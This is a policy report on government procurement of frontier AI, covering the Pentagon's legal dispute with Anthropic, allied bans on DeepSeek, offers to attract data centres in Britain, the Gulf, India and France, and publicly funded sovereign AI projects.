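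The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Congress wrote both with foreign threats in mind. According to Duffy, the government had publicly used the 2018 law only once before, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and only for intelligence contracts.

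Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She held that the 2010 law covers covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and does not cover a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies test each replacement first. The government eventually dropped the memo's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

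The remaining issue was trust, and the memo's reasons for distrusting Anthropic included its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also faulted the government for giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and for not seriously considering milder measures. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

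The appeals court was more deferential. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case record, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court supervision of how the military gets AI in wartime. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

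Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the word "manipulate" neutrally, as meaning roughly to operate or control something skilfully. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading makes the supplier's motive irrelevant. In the majority's words, the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

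Anthropic told the court that it has no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This is the majority's best technical point, because a military that wants to keep up must keep accepting new models, and a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks. But the Pentagon tests each version and can reject it, and the same worry applies to OpenAI.

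Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something underhanded, because the words around it in the statute include "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the defense secretary's demands and risking a designation. If her warning is right, OpenAI's remedy of ending the contract is weaker than it looks, because enforcing a limit on how its model works could itself count as manipulation.

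The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the statutes. The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. But Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the majority found that it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. The majority's explanation is plausible for a decision to remove Claude from military systems, since a buyer that insists on unrestricted use would reject a restricted product even if the supplier had said nothing publicly. It would be a poor explanation for Hegseth's order to contractors, which extended to business unrelated to the military, but that order was not before the appeals court.

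Lin and the majority also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to give Anthropic notice before acting. Lin saw no emergency that could justify acting first and hearing from the company later. The majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. It also held that any mistake had done no harm, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3.

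On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thought one likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the designation remains in force.

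### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government's first argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that it cannot become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeal.

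Pentagon officials said they had seen hints of such a veto. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor was Palantir, a data-analysis company.

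The phone call would worry any commander and is a good reason not to buy a product on those terms. The Venezuelan episode is weaker evidence because nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Even if the argument about accountability is right, it leaves open what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. The government could have ended its contract with Anthropic, which had offered to help it do so. The government replied that Claude would then remain in subcontractors' products. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The appeals court, however, thought a "clean break" was reasonable because checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and expensive.

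Critics call the designation retaliation, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the government itself. Duffy recounts that, before the deadline, a senior defence official told Axios the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand". The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, its newest and most dangerous model. It is hard to believe that officials who wanted to use this model feared sabotage from the company that made it.

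The episode came soon after a US delegation had promoted American AI systems at a summit in Delhi, and Chatham House called it a "hammer blow" to trust in American technology. The commercial damage is uncertain. The government cited reports of Anthropic's rapid growth in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then. Foreign buyers had less reason to worry about this dispute than about the June export directive, which cut off their own access.

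Other critics complained that Washington was harder on an American company than on its Chinese competitors. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* noted that DeepSeek had no supply-chain designation. The complaint is only partly right, because the Navy and the Pentagon had already banned their staff from using DeepSeek. The defence policy law signed in December 2025 also required the department to remove the company's models from its systems and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. But Hegseth's order of February 27 went further. Until Lin suspended it a month later, a contractor's unrelated commercial work with Anthropic was, on paper, a greater risk to its Pentagon business than similar work with DeepSeek.

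Duffy, Rosen and Chatham House criticize the Pentagon, but they do not want companies to set the rules of war either. Duffy wants Congress to write them. This would answer Thayer's objection, because voters can remove the legislators who set the limits. It would also keep a developer from losing business to a less scrupulous competitor, since the limits would apply to every supplier.

### How Britain, France and the EU buy

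Britain began by signing memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Its purchases have been modest. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to provide ChatGPT to about 2,500 staff, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public website, starting with advice for job seekers. Projects this small give ministers little leverage over either company, but they may help to build a relationship. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, British officials responded by proposing that the company expand in London.

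British forces' access to Claude depends partly on American decisions. Rosen identifies Palantir as the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the Ministry of Defence, which awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition at the end of 2025. If Palantir removes Claude from its military products to satisfy the Pentagon, British forces could lose it too, although their government has no dispute with Anthropic.

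Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, a minister can also exclude a supplier on national security grounds by putting it on a public debarment list. The minister must normally notify the supplier first, whereas Anthropic learned of its exclusion from a post on social media. Once notified, a supplier has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French AI developer Mistral. The agreement covers the armed services and several public research bodies, and the models run on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry did not disclose the agreement's value or publish any limits on how the models may be used.

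Hosting the models at home protects France from a sudden shutdown, but the Pentagon had much the same protection, since Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems. France also gains a supplier under its own law. No foreign government can order Mistral to stop serving the French army, and if Mistral ever refused a military use, French ministers and courts would settle the matter. In return, the army must accept any remaining gap between Mistral's models and the American ones, and it depends heavily on one company. The purchase also supports Mistral's business, so it is partly industrial policy.

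The EU has less freedom to favour its own companies. European procurement law and a World Trade Organization agreement generally require public buyers to treat American bidders equally, with exceptions for defence and security. The European Commission has therefore used criteria that do not mention nationality. In October 2025 it opened a tender for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years and scored bidders on eight measures of sovereignty, including the service's exposure to foreign law. An American company can bid, but no contract clause can exempt it from American law. The Commission's AI strategy, published the same month, also encouraged public bodies to consider European AI first, especially open-source tools.

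A preference only helps if a suitable European product exists. For the most demanding work, it often doesn't.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Allied governments have been more willing to exclude a Chinese developer than to favour a European one. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, Taiwan told its government agencies not to use the company's services, Australia banned them from all federal government systems and devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked them on work computers. The Czech government banned them across the state administration in July 2025. The usual reason was data security. DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company stores users' data on servers in China, where the authorities can demand it.

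Most of these bans are much narrower than what Hegseth announced against Anthropic. They restrict only what officials may use at work, so an Australian bank could keep using DeepSeek and still sell its services to the government. Italy went further when its privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but the regulator acted under data protection law rather than as a customer.

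Banning an app addresses only some of the risks of an open-weight model. If an agency runs downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own servers, its data does not have to go to China, but the model could still give politically slanted answers or write insecure code. Officials may not even know it is there, because a contractor can build it into a product under another name. To exclude the model reliably, a government would have to write the prohibition into its contracts and require suppliers to disclose which models they use.

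## Offers to bring frontier firms in: sites, power, tax and capital

Few importing countries buy enough from a frontier developer to influence it as a customer. Many try to attract developers' offices and data centres instead, hoping for jobs and tax revenue. Since the American actions against Anthropic in 2026, they have also hoped that hosting a developer will give them some protection against losing access to its models.

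### What each kind of offer is worth

Electricity is usually the most valuable thing a government can offer, and an early connection matters more than a low price. In Britain, the government promises data centres faster planning and power in areas called AI Growth Zones. According to the law firm CMS, it expects the scheme to save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity and to get it power up to five years sooner.

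A 500-megawatt site running constantly uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year, so the discount saves about £18 per megawatt-hour. British industrial users paid around £258 per megawatt-hour in 2023, against about £65 in the United States. The discount closes roughly a tenth of that gap.

Five years of extra operation would be worth far more. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That is about two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. The next dollar of compute might earn less, but a company in that position will pay a high price for power it can use now. Planning permission is valuable for the same reason.

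A company gains nothing from tax relief until it has a taxable profit in the country, so the relief has to last a long time. India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. India loses revenue mainly on data centres that would have been built there without the holiday.

Japan and Singapore have broad copyright exceptions that let developers train models on books, articles and pictures without buying licences. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion indicates the sums involved, although that case concerned pirated copies.

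Sovereign wealth funds can also invest directly. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Such a stake may earn a good return but brings little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board.

A stock exchange listing benefits the host country's banks and brokers more than the developer, which can usually raise as much money in New York alone. A non-binding memorandum of understanding is the cheapest offer a government can make.

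### Britain's approach to Anthropic

Soon after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting it to expand in the city. Civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then worked on proposals, backed by the prime minister's office, that they planned to present to Amodei on a visit in late May, Shah reported. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* says the proposals included a bigger office and a dual listing in London and New York, which one person familiar with the proposals called "the dream".

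On April 16, eleven days after the proposals became public, IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic was taking a London office with room for 800 people. It had just over 200 staff in the city at the time.

The push by British officials is unlikely to have caused Anthropic's London expansion, though City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* noted that the expansion followed it. Amodei had not yet made the visit at which officials meant to present their offer, and a company rarely finds and leases a building that size in a few weeks. Anthropic was already looking for more space in Dublin in December 2025, two months before the Pentagon's ultimatum, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025).

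Other companies were moving to London. OpenAI opened its first permanent British office, and the coding-tool maker Cursor announced a London headquarters. According to Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026), AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of office space in the city in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. A property developer quoted in the article said they came for the talent. The newcomers are also bidding up the pay of engineers whom British start-ups need.

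Anthropic listed in New York, where it began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised about £60 billion, compared with roughly £2 billion for all the companies that listed in London in 2025 combined.

British savers could still buy shares in the offering because Anthropic appointed an investment platform, RetailBook, to reach them. Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* reports that lawyers warn other American-listed companies may now skip a second listing in London. If the lawyers are right, Britain's rules have removed one reason to accept its offer.

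That August, Anthropic also agreed to spend $45 billion over six years renting computing capacity from Nscale, a London data-centre firm. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computers will be in West Virginia and that Nscale was about to list its shares in New York. By October the two companies were discussing a second deal of the same size, according to *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026). Britain may gain head-office jobs and some tax on Nscale's profits, but the United States gets the construction work, the local taxes on the site and any power to switch off the machines.

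### Memoranda and growth zones

Besides its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, Britain reached a similar agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Such agreements can lead to concrete work, as when Anthropic later won work on the government's website, but they contain no legally enforceable financial commitments. Singapore signed a memorandum with Anthropic on AI safety and testing in October 2026, when the company opened an office there. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that the announcement gave neither an investment figure nor a headcount.

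The OpenAI memorandum led to a much bigger announcement in September 2025, when OpenAI and Nscale presented Stargate UK, a plan for data centres at several sites, including Cobalt Park in the North East growth zone. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* states only that the company would "explore" taking up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000.

OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project on April 9, 2026, four days after news broke of the British offer to Anthropic. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* identified copyright as the main regulatory complaint.

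Both complaints were real, but OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. British electricity had been just as expensive when OpenAI announced the project. The government's discount, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland according to Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027*, was not due to start until April 2027.

The UK government has announced five growth zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that companies had "committed" more than £28 billion to them and that delivery was under way at several sites (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026). Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* describes that money and the 15,000 expected jobs as mainly commitments and forecasts. Lanarkshire has gone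 further than most by securing a £300 million financing package.

Even if companies spend the whole £28 billion (about $38 billion) on the five zones, the total will be less than Anthropic agreed to pay for one campus in West Virginia.

Ministers have used such numbers loosely. They said in September 2025, for example, that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. A freedom-of-information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later established that this was DSIT's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), by a blogger who advised on the group's research, reports that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone, and that nobody had planned any more.

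The zones have not clearly sped up building either. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* found that Culham, the first zone, was struggling to make progress.

The electricity grid is an even bigger obstacle than planning. About 315 data-centre projects in Great Britain are waiting for 73 gigawatts (GW) of connections, while only about 2 GW is connected, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026), which uses figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. Many of these projects are speculative and will never open, but they still hold places in the queue.

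Growth-zone projects get priority for grid connections, and their developers may build their own high-voltage lines. The October 2026 Budget then promised data centres faster connections, while projects were stalling in planning (Koopman, 2026, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*).

### The Gulf, India and France

Other governments have made larger offers, and here too the headline figures run well ahead of what developers have promised to do first.

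| Country | Main offer | What firms promised | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Site, power and finance for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi (May 2025) | OpenAI and partners: a 1 GW cluster, with the first 200 MW in 2026 | Under construction by late 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Sites and power from the state-owned company Humain, which also invested $3 billion in xAI | xAI: a 500 MW data centre (November 2025) | Humain had made its investment by February 2026, when the data centre was still a plan |
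| India | Tax holiday until 2047 (February 2026), plus subsidies from individual states | Google: $15 billion over 2026–2030. OpenAI: 100 MW with the Tata group, possibly growing to 1 GW | Most of the spending is due later in the decade |
| France | 35 prepared sites and nuclear power (February 2025) | Investors: €109 billion in total, including a 1 GW supercomputer from the cloud company Fluidstack | The Fluidstack project was still at the memorandum stage in March 2026 |

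The two Gulf states offer money that Britain and India would struggle to match. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it gets at home. That promise helps explain Washington's support, which matters because both Gulf states need American licences for the chips. Humain put $3 billion into xAI before there was any Saudi data centre for xAI to use.

The strongest evidence that investment has reached the UAE comes from Microsoft, which said it would have put more than $7.3 billion into the country between 2023 and the end of 2025, including a $1.5 billion stake in the Emirati company G42. The war with Iran then exposed a risk of building in the Gulf when drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026.

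India has a huge market and plenty of engineers, and its states compete for projects. Google chose Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh, for its project. The technology minister of neighbouring Karnataka, which did not get the project, put Andhra Pradesh's concessions at 220 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion), including discounted land and water. He had a political reason to make the deal sound expensive. If his figure is right, the concessions equal about a sixth of Google's planned investment.

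Unlike most of Europe, France has the advantage of a large supply of nuclear electricity, which it often exports. Its €109 billion total combines pledges from many investors over several years, and much of it is for general cloud services or Mistral, the French developer.

OpenAI's first stage is 20% of the advertised gigawatt in the UAE and 10% in India. Building in stages lets developers expand if demand grows and stop if it does not. For the host government, only the first stage is therefore a fair measure of the deal.

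### Why a whole laboratory cannot move

When the Pentagon turned on Anthropic, some Europeans suggested inviting the entire company to move to Europe. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), Leicht argued that such a move was impossible in the near term. In his view, a frontier developer is a fairly small group of people around an enormous supply of compute, but those Europeans were thinking of Anthropic as a group of engineers who might prefer Paris to San Francisco.

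To stay competitive after relocating, Anthropic would need as much compute as it was about to have in America, and just as soon. About a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were coming online for it at a single 2.2 GW American campus. The EU's entire public supercomputing network had roughly 57,000 AI chips.

The comparison is rough because the chips differ in computing power and the European figure omits private data centres. Including those would narrow the gap, but many belong to American cloud companies or already have customers. The EU's planned "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres, would not open before 2028.

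On the American side, Anthropic has since March signed agreements with Amazon for up to 5 GW of new capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another 5 GW, according to a statement carried by its investor GIC. Together these are about five times the power of all the data centres now connected in Great Britain.

Anthropic's financial commitments, which it would still have to meet if it moved its headquarters, have grown too. According to Forlini, its October prospectus listed $542 billion to $567 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure. Forlini reported the SpaceX deals and the leases for Anthropic's own data centres separately. By November 10 the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, were $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) adds that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after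 September 2026.

The second obstacle Leicht identified was capital. A frontier developer has to raise vast sums, and Anthropic was preparing to list in America ahead of OpenAI. Moving would have meant reassuring investors again and settling for what he called a "lukewarm listing" in London in late 2027. The Nasdaq offering in November supports his argument.

He also expected Washington to retaliate. If Anthropic became a European company, the US government could use export controls to cut off its American subsidiary's access to American compute. The June directive makes this threat credible. The November rule on rented compute would not apply to a European Anthropic, so officials would need a new order. They have shown they can write one quickly.

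Leicht bases this argument on the assumption that the next year or two will be decisive and that Anthropic believes so too, which makes even a temporary loss of compute unacceptable. A gradual move over ten years might look more reasonable if progress slowed, or if the US government made it impossible for the company to operate in the United States.

Leicht thought even making the offer could do harm. The administration knows Anthropic can't leave, so an invitation gives the company no bargaining power. A well-publicised one would also force it to refuse in public and help its opponents call it disloyal. He advised governments to avoid open letters and big statements. About a month later, the Financial Times reported the British proposals, which were far more modest than a relocation.

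### Does hosting part of a firm give a country leverage?

Leicht wants allied democracies to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business. He suggests that a coalition, perhaps starting with Canada and Europe and including Britain if possible, ask the developers what would persuade them to expand there. It could then offer government contracts, investment from pension funds, permission to build power plants beside data centres, and copyright rules as liberal as America's. He would present the plan to Washington as buying American.

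He expects a country to gain three benefits from hosting compute. It could threaten to switch the compute off, much as oil producers with small shares of world supply have influenced larger powers. It could enforce its contracts, because a developer that stopped supplying its best model would lose the use of its local data centre. It could also tax some of the profits if AI moves income from workers to companies.

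The US government refused to exempt Britain from the June 2026 export controls, and officials had indicated that any relief would more likely apply to the whole world (Koopman 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). This is a limited test of whether hosting frontier developers earns a country special treatment, because Britain had their staff and offices but little of their compute.

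In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*), despite planning an 800-person office in London. At the time, the US government was asking developers to let its agencies test new models first.

A data centre gives a host country more leverage than an office because chips are harder to move than people. But if a country hosting a gigawatt of Anthropic's servers in June 2026 had threatened to cut the power unless its hospitals regained access to Fable 5, Anthropic could not legally have agreed, because the order covered foreigners everywhere. The threat would have hurt the company and might have made it lobby harder in Washington, but it was already lobbying there.

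This leverage works better when the developer makes the decision. If Anthropic ran short of capacity and chose to serve American customers first, a host country that could shut a data centre would have a good chance of getting that decision reversed. Leicht's second benefit therefore protects a country from commercial decisions much more than from an American government order.

The size of the site also matters. A 200 MW site would be about 2% of the 10 GW in Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, so the company would survive losing it, although the loss would be expensive while compute is scarce. Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across different chips and cloud companies, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier, and this makes it less dependent on any one host country too.

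Leicht's example of a threat that could raise prices worldwide involves a group controlling 10% of the world's compute for running models. Countries outside the United States and China together have about 18% of AI compute, so those holding more than half of that share would have to act together. They would also have to accept losing their own AI services, damaging their reputation with investors and risking that Washington would stop their next delivery of chips.

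South Korea may have a better source of leverage in its memory chips, which are much harder for an American developer to replace than a Korean data centre. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's advanced memory chips, and OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with both in October 2025 to secure supplies.

### Local opposition

A national government can promise a site, but the people who live nearby bear many of the burdens, such as extra demand on local electricity and water supplies. In November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them.

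The votes bind only particular towns and counties, so they are unlikely to stop the American building programme. But they make suitable sites scarcer, which might help other countries bidding for these projects if their citizens were more welcoming.

*Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) describes mounting resistance from people who live near new data centres in Britain. Spotlight on Corruption found that the government had held no national public consultation on the growth zones, and that 79% of the organisations ministers met about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were businesses. Companies that will build and run the sites need to talk to ministers, but residents who first hear about a project after those meetings have little left to negotiate and are more likely to fight the planning application.

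The growth minister said in November that construction would continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure", according to Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*. The government is also trying to share the benefits with local communities. Councils in growth zones can keep the full increase in business property taxes for 25 years, and ministers are considering a "covenant" that would require data centres to invest in their local communities (Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). A covenant might win over some residents, but it would add to developers' costs, and OpenAI has already paused a UK project over the price of electricity.

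## Public money for domestic developers

A country that hosts an American developer's data centre still has no say when the US government orders that developer to withdraw a model. Many governments therefore spend public money on sovereign AI, meaning models, compute or both that foreign governments and firms cannot switch off. Most are buying something more modest than a rival to OpenAI, and their protection depends on what they buy.

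### Four degrees of independence

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says policymakers lack terms for "partial sovereignty", although AI systems mix domestic and foreign parts. A government can pay for any of four levels.

| What the country has | What still works after a foreign cutoff | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres | The installed chips | New chips, and usually the models too |
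| Open-weight models running on those machines | The versions already downloaded | New chips and better versions |
| A national model trained from scratch | The model, and the skill to train another | New chips |
| A developer at the frontier | Models as good as any foreign one | New chips, or the equipment to make them |

Governments that fund domestic developers most often pay for data centres. Abu Dhabi's government, for example, sponsors a $3.54 billion cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but the American company Oracle runs it. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that Nvidia supplies 45% of such infrastructure projects, and concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from one American product to another.

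American officials sell these systems as a form of sovereignty. "They build it; it's yours," the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments at the Delhi summit in February 2026. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) takes that as a real promise about where the machines are located and who operates them, but points out that the United States would keep its leverage over upgrades, replacement parts and access to frontier models.

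A government can run an open-weight model without a foreign developer's permission. Most governments that want their own model take an open-weight one and train it further on local data, which costs far less than training from scratch. About 40% of national model projects do train from scratch, including Switzerland's Apertus. Apertus performs well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

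No country except the United States and China has a developer at the frontier.

### Where the count of 135 projects comes from

On July 1, 2026, Kerry wrote that about 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. He named no source, but the figures probably come from an index that Pablo Chavez and two colleagues compiled at CNAS, though no published edition matches them exactly. Chavez wrote in Lawfare that he had found roughly 40 projects in 2024 and nearly 130, in more than 50 countries, by January 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez 2026) reports that the first edition of the index, published in April, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions.

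They are also out of date. By the end of June 2026 the index had 184 projects in 67 countries.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) has a low bar for inclusion. It leaves out the United States and China, but elsewhere it covers any project since December 2022 with at least $2 million in government money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. A project can qualify before anything is built if the government has made a documented commitment. Abu Dhabi's cloud and a $4.2 million computing grant at the University of Cape Town therefore each count as one project.

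Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent. Of the countries in the index, 40% have a single project.

### Europe's gigafactories and Mistral

The EU's biggest programme pays for compute that European developers would have to rent. The EU plans up to seven gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 (Open Future (2026), *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*). Together they would more than double the EU's AI compute (Stan (2026), *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

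The programme's headline budget is €30 billion, less than the value of Anthropic's first contract with Nscale. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion of the budget. Of the €10 billion in public money, the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 EU budget that governments have not yet adopted. The firm public commitment is therefore about €2 billion, or 7% of the headline budget.

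Public money also arrives late. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a site opens, but will not help to build it. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment. If member states match that share, public customers cover about a third of the cost, and the owners must find private customers for the rest.

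Those customers may well be American, because the tender allows large foreign cloud companies to act as anchor customers. The services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the programme is supposed to reduce those companies' dominance. The rule makes commercial sense, since an unused gigafactory would not help European developers either. But it means the programme could succeed as a business and still leave European developers with little of the capacity.

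The European Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025, and the tender opened on July 30, 2026. Bids for one part closed on December 3. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, moved the deadline for the other part to February 4, 2027, because some member states had not finished budgeting for their share (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites working within 18 months, around the second half of 2028.

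One group bidding for an AI gigafactory includes Nokia and Nscale and would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

France plans to put €100 million into the gigafactories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. It supports Mistral mostly as a customer, through the armed forces' agreement, and as a small shareholder. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, joined Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, but the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML provided €1.3 billion of it. By June 2026 Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise another $3.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*), as much as Anthropic spent on compute every two months in the spring.

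Other governments have built on Mistral's open-weight models. Chavez counted six such projects, including national models for Poland and Bulgaria. But he found none announced after February 2025, even though European politicians often talked about sovereignty that year. New European projects were more often training their own models.

### South Korea's national competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and Upstage, to compete in building models from scratch, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). The ministry set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained in 2027.

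The first cut, in January 2026, removed NC AI and Naver, the country's biggest internet company. Naver had reused an image-processing component of Alibaba's Qwen model, and the ministry decided that Naver's model was not independent enough. The ministry later added a start-up, Motif Technologies, to the three remaining teams.

SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, shows how companies and the government divided the costs. The company trained the model for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips that it bought itself, while two government agencies provided grants of an undisclosed size. It then released the weights for anyone to use, including commercially. The ministry has therefore drawn a lot of private spending into the project with a fairly small budget. This approach works in a country with several rich technology companies, but few importing countries have even one.

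### India's mission

India approved its national AI mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. Much of the money subsidises computing time. The government has brought together about 38,000 chips from private cloud companies. Start-ups and universities can rent these chips cheaply, and the government gives selected developers larger allocations to train models.

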